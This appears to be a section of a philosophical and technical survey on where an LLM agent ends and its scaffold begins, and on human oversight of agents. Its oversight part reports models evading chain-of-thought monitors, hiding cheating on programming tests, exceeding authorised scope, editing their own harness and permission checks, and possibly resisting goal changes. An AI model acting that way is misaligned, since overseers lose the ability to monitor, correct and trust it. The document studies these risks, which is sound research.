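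## Where the agent ends and its scaffold begins

Before deciding whether a system is an agent, people have to say what they count as the system. In the overnight repair, it could be several things, including the model alone or the model together with its scaffold. The goal, the notes and the spending cap were all outside the model, but they were part of the combined system from the start, and putting them there required no retraining.

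The boundary objection to the argument in *Critique of Agent Model* is that a scaffold isn't external to a system that includes it. Xing, Deng and Hou's premise that external scaffolding supplies much of the structure in current agents may be true of the model, but it is false of the larger system. The argument therefore shows at most that the model by itself is not an agent. Foster already accepts that, since he attributes agency only to a model embedded in its loop.

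Xing, Deng and Hou therefore need to specify which system they mean. In a passage Downes quotes, they describe GIC as providing all five capacities "within a single adaptive system". But GIC's world model is a separate component, so "single" can't mean one network.

Their critics also need a reason for drawing the agent's boundary where they do. If the boundary includes the developer, the system chose its own goal, because the developer chose it. By the same method, a carpenter and a hammer together form a system with goals, an identity and a capacity to learn.

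### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making choices of this kind. They start from the conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed, but count four of them, because they separate having goals from adapting in pursuit of them. Each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle:

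- **Individuality.** An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could include its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and the best policy for the program can differ between the two.
- **Source of action.** An agent originates what it does. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not originate its fall. In a causal model, the answer depends on the choice of variables, as it did for Kenton and colleagues' algorithm.
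- **Normativity.** An agent has goals. But every behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° could have the goal of outputting 20°, so an observer needs a principle for setting aside trivial goals.
- **Adaptivity.** An agent's inputs affect what it does. If any change in output counts as adapting, a fixed rule that links inputs to outputs is adaptive. If only a change in the rule counts, it isn't.

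A working thermostat set to 20° arguably meets all four conditions if the boundary includes the whole device and any change in output counts as adaptation. If only a change in its rule counts, it fails the last condition. If the boundary leaves out the dial, the goal comes from whoever turned it, much as the overnight agent's goal came from whoever typed the prompt. The room stays at the same temperature in all three cases. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* says the thermostat has no outcome model because its designers built the physics of temperature into it. That judgement also depends on whether the designers' knowledge counts as the device's own.

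Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work. They also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples support. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but the train is in fact moving at 100 km/h relative to the platform. Likewise, the developer's goal did in fact come from outside the model. If Abel and colleagues are right, it is a mistake to ask whether the overnight agent has internalised its goal without saying where the agent's boundary is.

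### Boundaries that explain behaviour

One could reply that some boundaries explain a system's behaviour better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's view of goals could become a rule for choosing frames, which would favour the one that best predicts or explains that behaviour.

Where to draw the boundary around an agent depends on what we want to explain. Suppose we want to explain why the overnight agent was leaving the live database alone. If the agent includes both the model and its scaffold, we can say that it was trying to stop the logouts and had a record that the live database was off limits. If the agent is only the model, we have to list what was in the context, because the same weights could have been drafting someone else's invoices at the same time. The narrower boundary works better for explaining why the developer's agent and her colleague's agent both run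 the tests before reporting a fix, since they share their weights. To explain why anyone was working on logouts at all, we have to include the developer and perhaps an angry customer.

Explanatory power therefore rules out most boundaries, such as one around the agent and the office coffee machine, but it leaves several. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but Xing, Deng and Hou need a single boundary that always excludes the scaffold. When we want to explain the pursuit of a goal over many steps, the best boundary usually includes the scaffold. Their case against fixed workflows is stronger. Someone who has read a workflow's code can predict the order of its steps, so describing the whole system as pursuing a goal adds little.

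In *Minimum Viable Interiority*, Ionescu, Khan and colleagues look for a boundary in the system's organisation. They ask how engineers could build one individual out of many models. Their design adapts Oliver Selfridge's 1959 model of perception, in which simple processes called daemons work in parallel. In their version, several models respond at once, and a selector turns their responses into a single action. A layer of the system is "functionally closed" if the events within it explain what it does. The individual has interiority if it has privileged access to the internal states that drive its actions. They present the proposal as a thought experiment and outline how to test it in simulation.

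If privileged access set the boundary, Codex's encrypted reasoning, which the user can't read, would plausibly be inside the overnight agent, while the notes file, which anyone with access to the folder can open, would be outside. But the scaffold handles both, so this boundary doesn't match the one between model and scaffold. Privacy also seems to have little to do with agency, since a person who lets everyone read her diary is no less of an agent.

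### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, ask where a person's mind ends. In one of their examples, the computer game Tetris, players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. A player can imagine the shape turning or press a button to turn it on the screen. In a science-fiction version, she could also use a brain implant that turns it as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers count using the implant as thinking. Pressing the button has the same computational structure as using the implant, except that it is "distributed across agent and computer instead of internalized within the agent".

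Tetris players often press the rotate button to find out whether a shape will fit, before they have decided where to put it. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select it, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the head. Clark and Chalmers conclude that pressing the button is part of the players' thinking, because a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head also counts when it happens outside it. Philosophers call this the parity argument.

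Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and goes there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory, so Clark and Chalmers think that Otto believed it before he opened his notebook. One could object that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. They reply that this explanation takes "one step too many", as would explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, so the difference between the two men's beliefs must be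 in their notebooks.

If Otto's notebook holds some of his beliefs, an agent's memory file might hold some of the agent's beliefs. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case clear, and the table applies them to three kinds of text the overnight agent might use.

| Feature | Agent's note about server time | Developer's project rules | Web page found during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
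| The agent rarely acts without it when it is relevant | Only if the scaffold loads it | Yes, they load every time | No |
| It is easy to access | Yes, once loaded | Yes, unless the prompt is very long | Only after a search |
| The agent trusts it automatically | Largely | Largely | It ought to check first |
| The agent accepted it in the past and stored it for that reason | Yes | No, the developer wrote them | No |

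The server-time note can serve the same role as Otto's notebook as long as the scaffold finds it when it is needed. Clark and Chalmers don't think it matters that Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, because Inga can't use her memory while she is asleep. But they accept that it would be a problem if the notebook were often missing when Otto needed it. A scaffold has the same problem if it fails to load the note when customers report lost shopping baskets.

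Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth feature is necessary, since people might acquire beliefs subliminally, without consciously accepting them. If it isn't necessary, even the rules the developer wrote could count as the agent's beliefs. They also leave open whether Otto would believe an entry someone else had slipped into his notebook.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a Claude Opus 4.7 agent that saved notes from requests for harsh criticism and later assessed an unrelated business argument. Without any memory, the agent asserted a flaw in none of 10 trials and praised the argument for rejecting a false choice. With a saved note, it asserted a flaw for all 10 notes tested and called the same move a straw man. It didn't check whether the note applied to the new task. This is one chosen example, and a note about what a user wants works more like an instruction than a belief.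 Zhao and Zhao's models, by contrast, often failed to act on their stored values. Whether an agent automatically trusts its notes should therefore be tested for each system and each kind of note.

### Coupled to it or part of it?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that the extended mind rests on a fallacy. They ask why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and suggest that Clark would have to answer that it was coupled to a mathematician. The error, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, is to infer that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract, for example, are coupled to the muscle but aren't part of it. Likewise, Otto's notebook may be only something he uses, even if he carries it everywhere and trusts it completely.

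For Adams and Aizawa, whether something is part of a mind depends on the processes inside it. They argue that thinking involves representations with nonderived content, which is meaning that doesn't come from social convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it should, and Otto's written words get their meaning the same way. Nobody could have made such an agreement about the firing of particular neurons, because people can't pick out the right neurons to assign a meaning to.

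By this standard, the server-time note is outside the agent's mind because it is an English sentence, whose meaning is conventional. The implications for the model are less clear. It learned from text whose meaning is also conventional, but Adams and Aizawa distinguish a representation's history from what gives it meaning. Although nobody pictured cars before someone invented them, a mental picture of a car doesn't need a convention to mean a car. The model's internal states might likewise have content of their own. If they don't, nothing in the system is cognitive, and moving the note into the weights wouldn't change that.

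Some of Adams and Aizawa's evidence is out of date. To show that brains process information in their own way, they contrasted brains with devices such as DVD players and mobile phones, which couldn't handle language or recognise faces in varied conditions. Machines can now do both, though perhaps not the way a brain does.

In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies that it would be just as silly to ask why a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thought it saw a spiral. A component doesn't need to think by itself; the right kind of coupling makes it part of a larger system that thinks. Clark also imagines Martians whose brains store images of printed pages to read later. The words on those pages have conventional meanings, but we would still count the store as part of a Martian's memory.

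Otto and the mathematician can already think, and the disagreement is about how far their minds extend. With an LLM agent like the overnight one, people disagree about whether there is an agent at all. The parity argument can therefore show that a memory file belongs to an agent if there is one, but not that a model with a memory file is an agent. Clark's reply about neurons is more useful to Foster, because if parts that can't think can make up a whole that does, the model and the scaffold could make up an agent even if neither is one separately.

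In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they require more than close coupling. The system as a whole must also take responsibility for its "semantic activity", roughly its dealings with meaning. If taking responsibility includes correcting its own mistakes, an agent that checks the server-time note against the logs and rewrites it comes closer to meeting the condition than one that only follows the note.

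### Memorising the rulebook

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese texts and an English rulebook. He knows no Chinese, but by following rules for matching symbols by their shapes, he sends out answers as good as a native speaker's. He concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. The "systems reply" is that the man is only part of a larger system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Foster's view of agency has the same form.

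Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that this is the reverse of Otto's case, in which Otto moves his memory out into a notebook.

Searle's answer was meant for people who attribute understanding to the whole system, but it also creates a difficulty for Xing, Deng and Hou. Memorising the rulebook is the most literal way to internalise it. If that doesn't create understanding, then copying a scaffold into a model's weights may not create agency. The first version of SR²AM did something close to such copying with its scaffold's planning routine.

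The parallel is imperfect because the rules in Searle's story stay the same, whereas SR²AM's planning changed during reinforcement learning. But if agency comes from that kind of change, it doesn't come from the planning's new location. Agency may also require less than understanding. Bacteria count as agents on some of the definitions above, though nobody supposes that they understand a language. Someone could therefore agree with Searle about Chinese and still call both the scaffolded and the trained system agents.

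Searle's argument would count against a GIC system as well as a scaffolded one. He thought that no program could produce understanding just by running, and that a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's. He also said we describe a thermostat as "perceiving" the temperature because our tools are extensions of our purposes. This fits the complaint that the overnight agent's goal belonged to the developer, but engineers' purposes would also shape a GIC system.

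Many philosophers reject Searle's answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole and Ned Block argue that a man who memorised the rules would not become the system, and that the result would be more like two people in one head, only one of whom knows Chinese. John Haugeland similarly holds that the man merely carries out the operations of another mind, so his failure to understand is irrelevant. Cole adds that if someone asked the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had for breakfast, the answers wouldn't be about Searle.

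Cole also imagines a single program that answers in Chinese and in Korean, with different memories and beliefs in each. He argues that there would be two minds, and that neither could be identical to the one machine running them both. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply. It suggests that the overnight agent might be something the model and scaffold create by running, as a games console creates a character, rather than the model alone or the two together. The developer's agent and her colleague's agent resemble Cole's two minds, since they share one set of weights but have separate notes files. On this view, the goal would belong to the agent itself rather than to the model or the scaffold, as a game character's courage belongs to the character rather than to the processor or the disk.

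### Agents made of parts

Companies and committees may be agents even though their parts are separate from one another. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) compares them with AI systems, since both could be non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society. Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit had earlier developed a theory of how a group can have judgements of its own.

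Their central problem also arises in scaffolds that use several model runs. Suppose three runs review a patch for the logout bug, and each accepts the patch only if it finds both that the expiry check causes the bug and that the patch corrects the check.

| | Is the expiry check the cause? | Does the patch correct it? | Accept the patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run B | Yes | No | No |
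| Run C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each run is consistent, but the majority votes endorse both reasons for accepting the patch and still reject it. The scaffold could restore consistency by taking votes only on the two reasons and deriving the conclusion from them, but the system would then accept a patch that two of its three runs reject. List and Pettit argue that, in general, a rational group's judgement on one question must depend on its members' judgements across a whole set of connected questions, not just that one, and that the group's rules determine how.

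Those rules are part of the group but not part of any member. This challenges the premise that only internalised structure counts towards agency, because much of a company's competence is in its procedures, the human equivalent of engineered workflows. If companies are agents, rules that connect the parts can contribute to the agency of the whole. A company can also amend many of its own procedures, which gives it more control over its structure than the overnight agent had over its permission settings.

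Xing, Deng and Hou could reply that a company's members were agents before they joined, whereas a model run may not be one. They could also side with philosophers who think group agency is only a useful fiction, because the members' actions explain everything the group does. These replies are hard to combine. If the real agents are always the individual members, then either the model runs are agents, which gives up the claim that current systems contain no agents, or the comparison shows nothing about systems whose parts aren't agents, which leaves the question about LLM agents open.

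### Agency as something people ascribe

Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is a status people give one another in social life, not a property that an individual has more or less of. They therefore reject an assumption shared by everyone discussed so far, that agency belongs to something, whether a model, a system or a company. On their view, the same program can be an agent to one observer and not to another, and adding structures to its weights would not settle whether it is an agent.

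The anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman describe agency along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame, having the right to act, and having duties. Either can be spread over several people and machines. Someone who walks to work has most of the flexibility and accountability for the trip. When she sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a company designed and built, both are divided differently, and people argue about who should answer for an accident.

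Timaite and Castelle compared six well-known definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s. Five located agency in an individual and left out accountability. The exception, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included obligations to other agents. *Critique of Agent Model* follows the majority, since none of its five dimensions is accountability, although it predicts that social interaction will arise from within an agentive system. Foster's account also concerns what the system does, so widening the boundary to include the scaffold as well as the model would not satisfy Timaite and Castelle either.

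They suggest testing whether people really treat AI systems as agents by asking if they would blame one for a failure, expect it to answer for its actions, or give it a gift and expect something in return. They thought blame would seem pointless because models in 2025 didn't keep learning. That reason is weaker now, because Cursor's Composer model learns from dissatisfied replies, and even the overnight agent could record a complaint in its notes and act differently the next night.

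Their view explains why people disagree about the same system, but it makes it difficult to say that anyone is wrong. A person who builds a shelter alone on an island is still acting, though nobody is there to hold her to account. And if a government gave a parking meter rights and duties, the meter would not be able to do anything new. Timaite and Castelle propose that society should license AI agents much as California has licensed self-driving cars, and sometimes withdrawn the licence. But a regulator would need grounds for granting a licence, and some would be facts about flexibility, such as whether a particular model in a particular scaffold can foresee what its next command will do.

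## What internalising agency would change for human oversight

A regulator that licenses an AI agent also needs ways to check what the agent does afterwards and to stop it. In the abstract of *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou list auditability, controllability and safety among their subjects. They describe agentive systems as having greater autonomy while they "remain under human oversight", but don't explain in the abstract how people would keep that oversight.

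A system can gain control over itself without people losing control over it. For example, the developer and the overnight agent can both rewrite the notes file, while neither can easily change the testing habit in the agent's weights. A GIC system that updated its own parameters would have an advantage over the developer, because it could change habits that she still couldn't read.

### What a person can read, edit or switch off

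The table compares the two places for each of the five dimensions.

| Function | In a prompt, file or code | In the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Read the instruction, reword it, or withdraw the task | Infer the goal from behaviour or probes, and retrain to change or remove it |
| Identity | Read the profile, compare it with older copies, correct or delete it | Measure traits in the activations, and steer or retrain them |
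| Decision-making | Read the rule for comparing options, change it, or turn it off | Read whatever reasoning the model writes, and influence it through prompts or training |
| Self-regulation | Read the caps and permission checks, and change or remove any of them | Observe when the model plans or stops, and retrain it if it chooses badly |
| Learning | Read each note, correct it, or stop the agent from saving more | Test for changed behaviour, restore an earlier version, or stop the training |

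People can stop the whole agent whether its agency is built into the model or supplied by scaffolding, as long as its commands pass through software they control. But if a bad goal is in the weights, ending a run doesn't remove it, so the next run starts with the same goal.

The advantage of text and code is largest for editing and switching off. Reading is less reliable because a prompt shows what the agent was told to do, which may not be the goal it follows. The models that kept seeking profit after Menon and colleagues rewrote their instructions were following a different goal.

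External structure also gives institutions something specific to regulate. Jia'an Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) recommends documenting which tools an agent has, which actions need approval, how the scaffold compacts the context and how long it keeps records. Actions that change something should be interruptible and reversible. Singapore's technology and media regulator (IMDA) similarly advises organisations to require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions, and to audit whether that oversight still works. Nowaczyk's *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) adds that separate components provide "natural choke points for safety checks" and let engineers try an agent with mock tools or read-only access first.

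### When external parts are hard to control

A scaffold can be as hard to oversee as a model. Liu warns that someone can tamper with a memory file to influence later behaviour, that compaction can hide how a session's history changed, and that handing work to sub-agents can give them more access than anyone intended. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that multi-agent systems split up decisions that a simpler system would make in one place. Each agent may use a different model and different tools, so an auditor has to trace who delegated what to whom.

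External structure doesn't have to be under human control either. *Self-Harness* (Hangfan Zhang, Shao Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that improves its own harness, partly because each model needs a different one and human experts can't keep tuning them all by hand. If such an agent could edit its own permission checks, having them in readable code would help an auditor afterwards but wouldn't restrain the agent at the time.

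Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) identifies four requirements for effective oversight: knowing what the system can do, seeing what it does, having meaningful control over it, and intervening in time. The sleeping developer had some of the first three through her settings and the run's records, but she couldn't intervene at two in the morning, and the classifier did that for her. Data & Society warns that companies often make users the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to do the job, so users risk becoming "liability sponges".

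Foster argues that limits on resources must take effect before an agent acts, because it is too late to react once an agent is out of control. He also asks who may create or change an agent's goal. Ordinary access control can prevent an unauthorised person from editing a file, but it cannot represent authority limited to a particular goal.

### Reasoning that people can read

The model's passing computation is easier to oversee than its weights, because today's models do much of their reasoning in words. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers, and a monitor, usually another model, can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why this can work:

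- **Necessity.** Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. To carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write it down. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text.
- **Propensity.** Models often write out their thoughts even when they don't have to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

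Necessity offers more assurance, but only against harm that takes a lot of reasoning, and deleting a customer database may take one command. Necessity also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, although models have so far tended to use words much as people do.

Korbak and colleagues warned that training could remove this advantage. When developers reward only correct answers, a model's reasoning may drift away from legible English. Rewarding the reasoning for being short or looking harmless may teach the model to leave things out of it. Some experimental architectures reason in numbers and might not need to write any of their reasoning down.

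Later evidence supports both the hope and the warning. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitoring the chain of thought worked better than monitoring actions alone, and that most of the leading models they compared were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models.

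According to the *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to. The company has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the distinction above, because monitoring depends on propensity in such tasks.

#### Training for readable reasoning

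Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested whether training could repair the damage. They first trained an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly. A judge model then scored its reasoning from 0 to 4 on coverage (whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer) and on legibility (whether a person can follow it). The combined score is √(coverage × legibility). On difficult science questions, the average combined score fell from 3.794 to 3.480. Reasoning that scores 4 on one measure and 3 on the other gets 3.46.

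Next, they rewarded the model for reasoning that gives away what its answer will be:

r_i = (1/|o_i|) [ log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log( (1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k) ) ].

Here x is the question, z_i is one of n chains of thought, o_i is the answer that followed it, |o_i| is the answer's length in tokens, and π is the probability the model gives. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log₂(0.8/0.35) = 1.19. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after all four chains, the reward is 0, because reading the chain doesn't help anyone predict the answer.

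The training also discouraged the model from changing which answers follow from a given chain, so that it couldn't easily earn the reward by inventing a private code. On the science questions, the best result recovered 56.3% of the lost score while keeping 80.2% of the savings in tokens. Anwar and colleagues also trained a smaller model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it. The share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, with few extra false alarms, though the monitor still missed most of it. When they rewarded longer reasoning instead, the monitor caught only 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain.

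Readable reasoning can still mislead a reader about which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each reasoning step contributed to the final answer. The text alone gave a reasonable indication of which steps mattered in wrong answers, but hardly any in correct ones. An auditor could therefore understand every sentence of the reasoning behind a successful repair and still not be able to tell which ones led to it.

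Outsiders also depend on what companies publish. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong training pressure on chains of thought and will report monitorability results for its leading reasoning models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for companies to disclose, and its audit found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each omitted at least one.

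### Explicit plans and separate modules

Moving a function into a learned system doesn't have to make it harder to inspect. A single long chain of reasoning is hard to supervise even when it is honest. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that wordy reasoning makes weaker models worse overseers and puts more strain on human readers. Deng and colleagues object that ordinary reasoning has no explicit planning structure to analyse or improve separately.

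A monitor can check SR²AM's written plans against results. If a plan predicts that an edit will make two tests pass and they still fail, the monitor can detect the mismatch without interpreting the rest of the reasoning. GIC's separate world model would allow a similar check. Engineers could give it an action, compare its prediction with the real result, and replace the module if it was often wrong. They would find it harder to tell a false prediction from a bad choice in a single undivided model.

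But a plan may not be the real reason for an action. The larger SR²AM learned from plans that an annotator had added to finished reasoning, so it may write a plan that summarises a decision it has already made. It also depends heavily on free-form reasoning, so an overseer who read only the plans would miss much of what produces the answers. A useful test would be to change a plan and check whether the action changes. Korbak and colleagues suggest the same kind of test for chains of thought.

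### Keeping goals and abilities apart

A designer could go further and separate what a system can do from what it wants. Agency involves goals, knowledge of the situation, and the ability to plan and act, and these don't have to come from the same source. For example, a patient wants to get better, a doctor diagnoses the problem and recommends a treatment, and the patient carries it out. Planning also doesn't require wanting the result. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to burgle the house.

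Eric Drexler builds on this kind of separation in his open agency model. He contrasts it with a unitary agent, whose goals and plans are internal and possibly secret. In an open agency:

1. People give a goal as a prompt to several generative models, which propose different plans.
2. Independent critics compare the plans and help to select one.
3. Task-oriented agents carry it out in small steps, within limits on time and budget.
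4. Separate monitors check the results and guide any changes to the plan.

For the logout bug, three models might propose repairs and two others criticise them. The developer would choose a repair, and an agent with access only to the login code would make the edit. The models that proposed the repairs would never have access to the customer database.

Drexler's model leaves to external scaffolding much of what *Critique of Agent Model* would build into the AI system. He expects this separation to make failures less catastrophic even if the individual models aren't perfectly aligned. He stresses that the parts are roles, so the same highly capable model could fill several of them. But that would weaken the independence he asks for, because critics that share the planner's weights may also share its blind spots.

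Separating the roles also doesn't guarantee that the planner will have no aims of its own. Drexler started from the view that LLMs produce varied outputs in response to prompts and don't seek goals. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to complete whole tasks. Training a powerful planner this way might accidentally instil goals, and its plans could then favour those goals even if other parts of the system carried them out.

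#### Would separate parts work as well?

The main practical objection is that parts trained together may work better than parts assembled from outside. The information an agent needs depends on its goal, and a good plan often includes gathering more. A planner that must get each fact from another system may fail to request the right ones. Bureaucracies have this problem, and so did Qian and colleagues' agents, which mostly failed to benefit from a perfect simulator they hadn't trained with.

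*PAN*, however, cites earlier work in which planning with a separate world model consistently outperformed both reactive and monolithic systems. That doesn't show that every function should be separate, and nobody has measured how much performance a full open agency would lose. Drexler accepts that a unitary agent may be more efficient for narrow tasks that require fast decisions, such as driving.

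Engineers could train separate modules together, which might keep most of the performance and some of the choke points for oversight. But they would have to keep the messages between modules understandable. Modules that learn together could develop a private code, as a model can between its reasoning and its answers, and an overseer might then see every message without understanding it.

### Does danger begin with genuine agency?

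Xing, Deng and Hou want to separate automation from agency partly so that people can understand "whether and what to fear". But an automated system can be dangerous without having goals of its own. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic judged that during cybersecurity tests its models had recklessly pursued goals that people had given them.

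OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in production, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was evaluating its own models, but the result suggests that self-restraint learned in training can make a system safer. However, Astra's reasoning also became harder to monitor, so overseers may have less warning when it does overstep, even if that happens less often.

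*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats agency as a source of danger. It warns that a generalist agent with superhuman abilities could be a serious threat even if its instinct for self-preservation were no stronger than a person's. One of its proposals is to use trustworthy AI without agency as a guardrail. The overnight agent's classifier served a similar purpose on a small scale, since it could block a command without a stake in whether the repair succeeded.

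Internalising all five functions could still add dangers that a reckless tool doesn't have. A developer can withdraw a goal she typed, but a system with a lasting goal of its own might have a reason to resist her changing it. If the system also updates its own weights, a regulator may have approved a version that is no longer running. Both dangers can arise however agency is defined, and a system could have one without the other.

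Some loss of control comes from delegation itself. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless car has to avoid an accident without time to consult anyone. The passenger who chose the destination therefore can't approve the braking before it happens.
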